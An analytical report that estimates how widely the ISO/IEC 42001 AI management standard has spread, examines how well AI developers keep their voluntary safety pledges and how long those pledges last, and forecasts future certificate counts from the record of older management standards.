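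## Early uptake of the AI management standard

Between 350 and 1,200 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates probably existed in mid-2026, two and a half years after ISO and IEC published the standard. The range is wide because most of the evidence comes from press releases, certifiers' totals and lists that other people have compiled from them. Even 1,200 is less than a sixth of the number of certificates that ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, had two years after publication.

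### Counting the certificates

The 2024 edition of the ISO Survey did not include ISO/IEC 42001, and GlobalSTD's summary of that edition lists sixteen other standards. The 2025 edition, which Global ACI announced on 12 October 2026, is the first to include it and counts certificates valid on 31 December 2025. That official count should replace any estimate for the same date compiled from announcements.

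Explore Agentic, an unsigned reference site, reports about 16 certified AI companies in mid-2025 and more than 100 certificate holders of all kinds by late January 2026. Other compilations list about 350 by mid-2026. In an October 2026 press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra said it was one of "fewer than 400 organizations worldwide" to hold the certification. That figure is weak support for the compilations, because Aventra may have taken it from one of them and has a reason to prefer a low number when advertising its place in an "elite tier".

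Lists like these miss some certificate holders. Mirtsch and colleagues' search of German company websites for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates would have found only 44% of one certifier's clients. If the lists for ISO/IEC 42001 include the same share of holders, a count of 350 implies about 800. A list that relies on English-language announcements would also miss most Chinese holders. China has 34% of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and the same share of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would raise the total to about 1,200, the top of the range. The actual total is more likely in the lower half, since companies still have reason to announce a certificate this new. But Chinese firms often collect certificates to earn points in public tenders, and a surge in certification there could push the total well above the range.

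Certifiers' own counts offer a check on the totals of 350 and 1,200. DNV, a large certification body, had issued 46 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026, six of them in Italy, according to Savini (2026) in *Cyber security e AI*. That would be 13% of the lower total or 4% of the higher. The Spanish certifier LGAI Technological Center (2026) numbered a certificate of 7 August "AI-0029/26", which may mean that it was the 29th that year. If so, the two firms would together account for more than a fifth of 350, which suggests that 350 is too low.

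National records add little so far. The table of certified sites in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, has no row for AI management. Its smallest row, for IT services, has 648 sites, so Italy presumably had fewer for AI. Buyers can check a particular certificate holder in IAF CertSearch, the database behind the survey. But according to Tesseract Academy, users cannot list certificates by certification body, so an outsider cannot count them one certifier at a time.

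People disagree even about who was certified first, possibly because there is no public list. Savini names the IT services company Cognizant, on 16 December 2024. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* names Anthropic, in January 2025. But AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had announced an accredited certificate in November 2024.

Unaccredited certificates further complicate the total, because counts compiled from press releases include them and the ISO Survey does not. If 100 of 350 known certificates were unaccredited, the survey would include at most 250 of them. Some accredited German certificates may also be missing from the survey, since DAkkS does not require certifiers to upload their data. The official count could therefore be below 350 even if the estimate were right.

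### Accreditation dates and the delay in the count

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certification bodies that audit AI management systems, in July 2025. Until then, accreditation bodies had no published international rules on how long an AI audit should take or what its auditors should know. But the general rules for certification bodies already applied, and AWS described its 2024 certificate as accredited, so Tesseract Academy overstates the gap when it concludes that certificates from the nineteen months before ISO/IEC 42006 had "no scheme behind them".

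| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Japan's ISMS-AC starts taking applications from certifiers |
| During 2025 | Italy's Accredia completes its pilot accreditations |
| 17 November 2025 | BSI announces British accreditation (UKAS), in addition to Dutch (RvA) |
| 26 February 2026 | The German certifier DQS announces American accreditation (ANAB) |
| 10 March 2026 | BSI announces American accreditation (ANAB) |
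| By 31 March 2026 | ISMS-AC has accredited two certifiers |
| By 13 July 2026 | Bureau Veritas has Italian accreditation |

These dates come from the organisations' own publications: BSI (2025), BSI (2026), DQS, Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), Accredia's annual report and ISMS-AC's business plan, *2026年度事業計画書* (2026). They may not mark each country's first accreditation. AWS's certificate implies that some accreditation body had approved a certifier by November 2024.

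Sources disagree on the British date. CEPA puts it in January 2026, two months after BSI's announcement. Nine months after the announcement, Tesseract Academy searched 9,278 records from the UKAS register and found no mention of the standard, but the search may have missed the documents that list what each certifier can audit. BSI's notice is the best evidence for the date.

Some certifiers were still waiting for accreditation in 2026. The Taiwanese firm ARES applied to ANAB on 11 November 2025 and remained on ANAB's list of applicants more than five months later. The list also includes a 2019 application for another standard, so a long wait does not always mean there is a backlog.

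Late accreditation delays the count in two ways. Suppose a firm hires a newly accredited certifier in March 2026 and takes nine months to prepare and pass the audits. Its certificate dates from December 2026 and appears in a survey that will probably come out in autumn 2027, eighteen months after the firm decided to seek certification. A firm that chose an unaccredited certifier in 2024 may not appear until that certifier gains accreditation and reissues the certificate. Certificates reflecting several years of demand can then enter the count at once, and the jump would look like a sudden rise in interest.

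But a shortage of accredited certifiers need not slow a new standard's spread for long. Accredia's report also covers UNI/PdR 125, an Italian standard for managing gender equality at work. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of accredited certifiers rose from 18 to 47, and the number of certified sites from 823 to 8,388. By the end of 2025, 46,008 sites were certified. Italian employers had strong reasons to get certified, because a certificate lowers their social security contributions and earns them extra points in public tenders. Certifiers evidently train auditors quickly when enough clients will pay.

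AI auditors are probably harder to train. Savini lists twelve standards that an auditor must know to understand ISO/IEC 42001 properly, and ISO/IEC 42006 refers to six of them for certification. Even so, the Italian case makes it doubtful that a shortage of auditors alone explains the low numbers.

### Holders and the scope of their certificates

Early certificate holders include the large cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each for parts of its AI business. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI also hold certificates, and AI Governance Handbook lists IBM, for its Granite models, and the automation company UiPath.

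Consultancies were also early to get certified. KPMG (2025) announced in December 2025 that its international entity had a certificate, after its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States. KPMG therefore had at least five certified entities, which a count by brand would record as one. Its Swiss company also offers certification, and a company brochure (KPMG, 2025) describes it as one of the first accredited certifiers for the standard.

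Small software vendors make up another group. Dynascale, an Isle of Man company that sells AI and workforce software, got its ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates together after a combined audit, as reported in iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). Aventra already had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a report from SOC 2, an American type of security audit. A few holders, including Singapore's Changi Airport and the Saudi standards body, are neither technology firms nor consultancies. The Saudi body became BSI's first certified client in the country, according to BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026).

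These examples suggest that the standard spreads mainly among firms that already pay for security audits. Almost 97,000 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates existed at the end of 2024, and the AI standard has at most about 1% as many. The two standards share a structure, which lowers the cost of the second but also encourages firms to reuse their approach to security risks. Savini reports that a common problem in the first audit stage is that firms have assessed AI risks as they would for ISO/IEC 27001, starting from information and assets instead of their objectives for AI. In the second stage, firms often struggle to link risks to each phase of an AI system's life and to choose measures for validating the system.

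Certificates also differ enormously in what they cover:

| Holder | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| AWS | Four named services |
| NTT DATA (Japan) | One generative AI product for customers |
| Uniadex (Japan) | One internal chat application |
| Almawave (Italy) | One AI platform |
| Auditdata (Denmark) | The firm's own use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work |
| EY S.p.A. (Italy) | Services including accounting audits and financial and strategic consulting |

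The Japanese scopes come from TÜV Rheinland (2025, 2026). The company's Japanese branch issued its first certificate only in December 2025. DNV's *Almawave earns ISO/IEC 42001 certification* describes the Italian platform. The last two scopes are printed on the certificates, Auditdata (2026) and Certiquality (2025).

The survey counts each certificate once, so Uniadex's certificate for a chat tool counts as much as Amazon's for four services, which have far more users. Auditdata's certificate covers how its staff use AI, but a customer could easily misread it as covering AI features in the company's products.

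The certificate that LGAI Technological Center issued to the audit company Qualifyze has an even stranger scope. It certifies an AI management system, but its scope text describes "the Information Security Management System" behind Qualifyze's services. Somebody may have copied the wording from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A clerical error does not prove that the audit was careless, but neither party seems to have caught it before the certificate was issued.

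### Buyers' questionnaires and public tenders

Aventra's announcement is mostly about sales. The company argues that corporate buyers delay software purchases for months while they assess the risks, and that its certificate lets them "entirely bypass" such reviews. This is optimistic, because the certificate does not cover the product, so a careful buyer still has to ask about it. But a certificate can shorten the buyer's questionnaire, because it covers policies and responsibilities.

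The pattern of adoption fits this motive. The accounting and advisory firm BDO observes in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that certification is less common among organisations that use AI only internally. These organisations have no customers to reassure about their AI. Explore Agentic reports that buyers now ask about the standard in tenders. Neither source gives the number of contracts that require a certificate, which would be far better evidence of future demand than general interest. Even a written requirement does not guarantee compliance on time, as most of Ford's suppliers missed the deadline they were given.

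Public purchasing rules appear to be at an earlier stage. In 2025 Accredia issued guidelines on how public bodies should refer to standards and accredited certificates in tender notices, with a section on AI. The guidelines help officials who already want to ask for a certificate, but they do not require anyone to ask for one. By April 2026 India's accreditation body, NABCB, had a checklist for AI certifiers, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), so Indian buyers can at least expect a local supply of accredited audits.

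Japan published the standard as a national standard on 20 August 2025, which makes it easier for Japanese agencies to cite. But the Japan AI Safety Institute's *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025年度活動報告書* (2026) argues that certification alone cannot guarantee adequate governance of AI, because the technology keeps changing after the audit. If public buyers share this view, they may ask for tests of the AI system instead of a certificate, or in addition to one.

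### State laws in the United States

In some American states, following a recognised framework can help a company defend itself if it is accused of breaking the state's AI law. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise followed such a framework, and it named ISO/IEC 42001 as one. Texas has had a similar defence in force since January 2026. Its law names the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and accepts other recognised ones.

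These laws are a weak incentive to get certified. A company can follow the NIST framework for free and without an outside audit. A certificate might help convince a court, but the defence does not require one. Colorado's legislature also moved the start of its law from February to the end of June 2026, so nobody could have used that defence during the standard's first two and a half years. Some firms may have prepared early, but a postponed law gave them little reason to pay for yearly audits.

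### The EU's postponed duties and its own standard

The AI Act should be a stronger influence, since it imposes duties on high-risk AI, backed by fines. Under the original timetable, which the Japan AI Safety Institute summarises, most of the Act would apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for high-risk AI in products that the EU already regulates. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A firm with a listed use that planned to get certified before August 2026 has gained sixteen months and can reasonably wait.

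ISO/IEC 42001 also does not give a firm the legal benefit it might expect, which matters more than the delay. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. Authorities presume that a provider meets this duty if it follows a harmonised standard, but a standard counts as harmonised only after the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

European standards bodies wrote a separate standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets a firm set its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas the Act sets requirements that each high-risk system must meet. The draft went to public consultation in October 2025, and the final version came out in July 2026.

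The names are easy to confuse because Europe has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 itself. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes the adoption, and iTeh Standards' *March 2026* (2026) lists the result as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Adoption makes it a European standard but not a harmonised one, and Accredia described the international version as not yet harmonised with the Act.

EN 18286 could reduce demand for ISO/IEC 42001 or increase it. A provider with a limited budget and a legal duty will probably start with EN 18286, because it helps meet that duty. But the two standards overlap, so a firm that has built a system for one can add the other fairly cheaply, and customers outside Europe are more likely to recognise the ISO certificate. EN 18286 may not lead to many certificates of its own, since the Act lets most providers of listed high-risk uses assess themselves. Earlier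 European product laws offered a similar presumption of conformity for ISO 9000 and had no clear lasting effect on how fast certificates spread in Europe.

### Older standards at the same age

The next table sets the AI standard beside others that were two to five years old.

| Standard | Years since publication | Count |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI) | 2½ | c. 350 to 1,200 |
| ISO 45001 (workplace safety) | 2 | 190,429 |
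| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | 2 | 7,732 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 4 | 22,897 |
| ISO 37001 (bribery) | 4 | 2,065 |
| ISO 44001 (partnerships) | 5 | 118 |

ISO 9001 is missing because ISO first surveyed it when the standard was almost six years old. The workplace safety count is a poor comparison because most of the firms it counts had moved from OHSAS 18001.

The information security standard also had a head start, though a smaller one. Its two-year count came nine years after the British specification BS 7799-2 was published in 1998, whereas the AI standard had no such forerunner.

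The AI standard has spread much faster than the information security standard did, counting from the British specification for information security, BS 7799-2. Japan's register had 144 information security certificates in March 2003, about five years after that specification appeared. If Japan had at least a quarter of the world's certificates then, the world total was below 600. ISO/IEC 42001 probably reached a similar number in half the time. It should be faster, though, because it can draw on tens of thousands of firms that already have a security certificate, and because far more people in 2026 worry about AI than worried about information security in 1998.

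The environmental standard cannot settle the matter, because its 22,897 certificates at four years came eight years after its own British forerunner.

Among the smaller standards, the anti-bribery standard is probably the closest match. Accredia counted 673 sites certified to it in Italy at the end of 2018, two years after publication. At Italy's 2024 ratio of about 2.4 sites per certificate, that would be roughly 280 certificates. This is almost as many as the low estimate for AI certificates worldwide two and a half years after the AI standard's publication. Yet the anti-bribery standard still had fewer than 10,000 certificates after eight years.

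The early numbers therefore rule out very little. ISO/IEC 42001 has already passed the smallest standards in the survey, but it is far behind ISO/IEC 27001 unless one allows for the head start that standard got from its British forerunner. It could still develop like either the anti-bribery standard or the information security standard.

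## Safety commitments by AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have also made public safety promises, usually at a government's request. About fifty companies have signed at least one of the four main pledges since 2023, and most of the large developers have published the documents they promised. But four of them have weakened their most demanding promise, which was to pause if a model came close to being too dangerous. The number of signatories did not change when they did this.

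### Who has signed

The table shows the four pledges and the Hiroshima framework, under which companies file reports.

| Pledge | Opened | First count | Later counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 | 15 in September 2023, 16 in July 2024 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 | 20 by February 2025 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | February 2025 | 13 promised a report | 25 reported in 2025, 35 in 2026 |
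| EU code of practice | July 2025 | 26 | 28 in April 2026, 21 in August 2026 |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 9 or 10 | – |

The White House obtained eight promises from each company, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple was the last to sign, a year after the first seven, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

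At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and respond to severe risks. The UK government, a co-host, announced that in extreme cases the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The government added new names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), up to 7 February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, puts the number of companies that joined later at four.

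The Hiroshima framework comes from the G7 group of rich democracies, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the reports. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists the thirteen companies that promised a report at the launch, mostly large American and Japanese firms. Any organisation can take part, and the OECD list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea, so it is not a count of AI developers.

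The EU code helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which bind them whether or not they sign the code. Meta refused to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the counts above exclude it.

The number of signatories to the code has since fallen. In April 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission listed 28 companies as signatories. By 1 August, eight of them were no longer listed and one new company had joined. All eight were small firms. The Commission did not say why they were no longer listed. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they did not provide the kind of models the code covers.

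The latest pledge is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the French presidency published on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promise, among other things, to build shutdown mechanisms into their models and to share warnings of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists date from the day after the signing, so these early counts are uncertain. Neither list includes Google, Meta, the United States or China.

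### A small group without an auditor

The total number of signatures overstates how far the pledges have spread. The latest lists for the White House, Seoul, EU and Paris pledges contain 67 signatures from only 41 companies, counting xAI's partial signature and the Dutch list for Paris. Only four companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed all four pledges and filed a Hiroshima report in 2026. Two important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are on none of the lists.

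AI developers' safety commitments have little in common with the 1.6 million ISO 9001 certificates. A company can sign a pledge in a day, typically because a government has invited it to a summit, and no accredited auditor checks whether it does what it promised. The OECD states that it does not review or verify the Hiroshima reports that organisations submit.

The signer can also rewrite many of the terms, which the holder of an ISO certificate cannot do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. Frequent revision can be justified, since the models change quickly and a framework from 2023 would miss many of today's risks. But it means that "Anthropic has a safety framework" was true in both 2023 and 2026 even though the framework's content changed considerably.

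### Evidence on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They scored sixteen companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

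Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest the pledge was closer to what the first group already did. If so, predictions based on early signers will overestimate how well later signers keep the pledge.

Scores also differed widely between promises. The sixteen companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and a thief would need to copy it, and eleven scored zero. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but eight of the companies don't make models that produce either and mostly got their points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

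A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would score badly. Some signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, also mostly use other companies' models and may have few weights to protect. But the scores may also overstate the pledge's effect. All sixteen companies report what their models can do, which they would surely do without the pledge to attract customers. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the companies changed because they signed.

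### Evidence on the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul frameworks were due at the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that did not fully match the promise, and the other six had published nothing.

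Two of those six, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral shows how little a signature can prove. It signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call, and promised a Hiroshima report that the OECD had not published by the end of November 2026. It may have given EU officials a framework privately, but outsiders cannot check that.

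AI developers do not promise much in the twelve published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria, based largely on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

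Stelling and colleagues assessed the contents of the documents rather than the companies' conduct, so these low scores do not mean that companies broke their word. But most of the frameworks use vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, so an outsider could rarely show that a company had violated them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes an index that tries to grade what companies do as well as what they write. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Mistral signed the EU code but came last with an F, below Meta, which had refused to sign and got a D+. The indicators include participation in several pledges, so using the grades as proof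 that signing makes companies safer would be circular.

The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some have made a pause conditional on what their competitors do. Anthropic changed its pledge in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its framework, two years and five months after the first version. All four companies still count as Seoul signatories. The EU list, by contrast, shrank by a quarter in 2026 but lost no large developers.

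### Why an S-curve says little about twenty firms

The ceiling of a logistic curve can be calculated from three equally spaced counts, but for earlier management standards the result was usually wrong. The Seoul commitments had 16 signatories in May 2024, 20 in February 2025 and still 20 in late 2025. The same formula gives them a ceiling of 20, which is just the latest count.

The next table shows what the formula would have given if a few more companies had signed by late 2025.

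| Third count | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 20 (actual) | 20 |
| 22 | 23 |
| 23 | 28 |
| 24 | 40 |
| 25 | none |

If five more companies signed, the curve would have no ceiling, because growth from 16 to 20 to 25 is exactly exponential. If a minister persuaded just one more company to sign, the forecast could change from 28 companies to 40. No statistical technique can fix this, because twenty firms provide too little data.

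The logistic curve assumes that companies gradually imitate one another, but 16 of the 20 companies signed at Seoul on the same day because two governments had asked them to. The curve's upper limit depends on how many companies build advanced models and which ones the organisers invite. A forecaster can estimate both more reliably by listing the companies than by fitting a curve.

### How long promises last

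A better question is how many promises are still in force, and kept, a given number of years after the signing. Medical researchers measure the survival of patients in the same way. For promises, the usual formula is:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

S(t) is the share of promises that survive t years, n is the number in force at the start of each year, and d is the number that companies break, weaken or drop during that year. If a law takes over a promise, the promise leaves n but does not count toward d.

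Suppose ten companies make the same promise and two break it in the first year. A law then makes the promise mandatory for four of the remaining eight, and one of the other four breaks it in the second year. The estimated share of voluntary promises that last two years is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Counting three failures among ten companies would give 70%, which is too high because only four companies could still break a voluntary promise in the second year. The estimate assumes that the four promises that became law would otherwise have lasted as well as the others, which may be wrong if lawmakers mainly target the largest developers.

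The record is too short and patchy for a full calculation, but it allows some simple checks.

| Promise | Time allowed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Give a British institute access to models before release | about 6 months | 1 of 4 |
| File a first Hiroshima report | 9 months | 13 of 13 |
| File another Hiroshima report in 2026 | 22 months | 10 of 13 |
| Publish a Seoul framework | up to 19 months | 12 of 20 |

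The first row concerns an agreement made at Britain's Bletchley summit in November 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report from April 2024 that three of the four developers had not yet given access. Some of the three may not have broken the agreement, since a developer with no new model to release would have had little to share.

The Hiroshima rows track the thirteen companies that promised a report at the launch. Twelve had published one by 23 April 2025, and Amazon published its report at the end of October. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks have not reported again in 2026, but the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* sets 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its next analysis, so they may just be late.

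Newcomers have been much less reliable than organisations that had reported before. In May 2026 the OECD named 56 organisations that had promised to report under a new, simpler version of the framework (OECD, 2026). By the end of November, 11 of the 16 previous reporters had reported again, but only 10 of the 40 newcomers had reported at all. Another 14 organisations, including Anthropic, had reported without publicly promising to. Governments often announce the number of pledges on launch day, but in this case it was a poor guide to how many organisations would follow through.

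All these shares have wide margins of error. If the Seoul signatories were a random sample, 12 out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate between about 39% and 78%. The uncertainty is larger than that because a few developers watch each other closely and tend to change their policies together. Easier promises also seem to last longer. A company can publish a report with little sacrifice, but it could lose its lead if it paused development.

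Measuring how long a commitment survives requires a fixed text to compare it with, ideally the wording on the day it was signed. Anthropic and OpenAI now say that they support a slowdown or pause of AI development, but only if several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms that each can verify. A promise with such conditions could survive for decades because nobody has to act on it until they are met. It should count as a new, weaker promise, and the older pause pledge should count as ended.

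### Responsible Care and the UN Global Compact

Two older schemes have run long enough to show what can happen to voluntary promises over a decade or more.

The American chemical industry's main association introduced its Responsible Care program in the late 1980s, after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal in India. Members had to adopt codes on areas such as pollution and accident prevention, but the association did not punish those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Firms that polluted more than was typical in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. The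 association eventually required members to be certified by outside auditors.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 41% for the other signatories. This looks better than the record of Responsible Care, but the study counted published documents, and chemical firms would probably have done well on that measure too. The poor results of Responsible Care came to light only because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they were members. AI has no comparable public record of harm or near misses that covers both signatories and non-signatories.

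The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It does not audit them, but each company must publish a yearly progress report. If a company misses the deadline, the Compact first labels it as not communicating and later expels it. By early 2012, the Compact had expelled roughly 3,000 companies and roughly 7,000 remained, so about three in ten of the companies that had joined had failed even to publish the required report.

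This is not a proper survival rate, because the companies joined in different years and some left for other reasons. Many of those expelled were small firms, so the share is probably too high for large AI developers, but it is more relevant to the many small organisations that now promise Hiroshima reports. The expulsion rule is also useful because it gives each failure a date. The Seoul commitments have no such rule, which is why Mistral and Z.ai remain signatories well over a year after their frameworks were due.

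### When a pledge becomes law

Some of these promises are becoming legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and justify any major change. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

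The EU code is somewhere between a pledge and a law. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission has said that for signatories it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. For developers of the most advanced models, following the code includes giving EU officials a safety framework. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Its refusal is therefore better evidence of how it prefers to show compliance than of what duties it has.

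These laws make a simple count of voluntary pledges misleading in both directions. If a thirteenth Seoul signatory publishes a framework in 2027, it may be keeping its promise late or complying with California law. If companies stop mentioning their White House commitments, they have not necessarily abandoned them, because the original terms ended those commitments once regulation covered the same issues. A useful record would sort each promise into one of three groups: still voluntary and kept, weakened or broken, and replaced by law. Most of the large American developers' frameworks moved into the third group in January 2026, while those of smaller developers such as Magic and Cohere are probably still in the first.

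Legal enforcement can also discourage firm promises, because a developer that risks a fine for violating its own framework has a reason to remove specific limits from it. This may partly explain why the pause pledges weakened. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework a month after SB 53 took effect, which fits this explanation, but competition would explain the change just as well. The Future of Life Institute also found that five developers, including Anthropic, had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The laws may therefore be producing longer documents with fewer firm promises.

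## Forecasts for AI governance from the base rates

ISO/IEC 42001 will probably have about 2,400 valid certificates at the end of 2028, 4,100 at the end of 2030 and 7,000 at the end of 2033. These are this report's own estimates, calculated from the record of older standards. Each is a median, so the true count is as likely to be above it as below. There is a one-in-ten chance that the count will fall below the 80% range and the same chance that it will fall above it.

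| End of | Years since publication | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 | 2,400 | 900 to 6,400 |
| 2030 | 7 | 4,100 | 1,000 to 17,000 |
| 2033 | 10 | 7,000 | 900 to 58,000 |

The median forecast for 2033 would put the AI standard between the current totals for the business continuity and anti-bribery standards. The AI standard has only a small chance of matching the total that ISO 14001, the environmental standard, had at ten years.

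### Reference-class forecasting and its record

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. His team expected to finish in about two years, but the book took eight. After they made this estimate, Kahneman asked a colleague, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years.

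Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned the lesson into a procedure in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). A forecaster finds the average outcome in a reference class, makes an estimate from the details of the new case, and then moves this estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well estimates of this kind have predicted outcomes. Suppose a team expects to need two years, similar teams took eight on average, and ρ is 0.25. The corrected estimate is 8 + 0.25 × (2 − 8), or 6.5 years.

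The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg brought the method into public works. Under British government guidance that he helped write in 2004, promoters of a rail project were to add 40% to their cost estimate if they could accept an even chance of an overrun, and 57% if they could accept only a one-in-five chance. The method was first applied to a planned Edinburgh tram line, which its promoters expected to cost £320 million. The cautious version of the method gave £400 million. The city later built a shorter network from parts of two lines for about £776 million, so the comparison is imperfect, but even the cautious figure may have been too low.

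Other evidence is more favourable. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with common alternatives on real projects, and it did best for both cost and time. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a large forecasting tournament on world politics, a short training course improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, and forecasters who mentioned comparable cases tended to do better.

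Most of this record comes from classes with dozens or hundreds of similar cases. Management standards have only eight usable cases at ten years, and these differ enormously. The method is therefore better at showing how wide the range should be than at finding the right median.

### The quantity to forecast

ISO counts a certificate as valid if an accredited certification body issued it in the survey year or the two years before and it is still valid on 31 December. The forecast uses this definition and the first edition of the ISO Survey that covers each date. It ignores later corrections because they have sometimes changed a year's total by more than a tenth. Some German certificates may be missing from the survey data.

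The 2025 edition of the survey includes the AI standard, but Global ACI's notice gives separate totals only for quality, environment and workplace safety, so the number of AI certificates can only be checked roughly. The edition has more than 3.28 million certificates overall, which leaves about 330,000 for all the other standards, up from 271,000 a year earlier. If information security had grown by 16% and the rest by 9%, these other standards would have reached about 302,000. The remaining 28,000 or so must come from faster growth, late uploads, or the two standards new to the survey, on AI and legal compliance.

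Most of the 28,000 probably has nothing to do with AI. But even a tenth of it would be more than twice the highest estimate for mid-2026 (1,200). The official figure could therefore be well above the counts in the compiled lists, and it should replace the starting estimate below.

### The average of the older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 will be ten years old in December 2033. Eight of the surveyed standards can be compared fairly cleanly at that age. The others are younger or were a different age in the 2020 to 2024 survey editions.

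| Standard | Ten years after ISO published it | Ten years after its British forerunner |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 223,299 | at most 27,816 |
| Environment | c. 128,000 | 49,440 |
| Information security | 27,536 | 9,246 |
| Energy | c. 23,000 | |
| Business continuity | 3,200 | |
| Road traffic safety | 1,550 | |
| Physical assets | 687 | |
| Sustainable events | 247 | |

The geometric mean of the middle column is about 7,900. Using a geometric mean keeps one very large standard from dominating the average. If the eight standards are a fair sample, the 80% range is 330 to 190,000.

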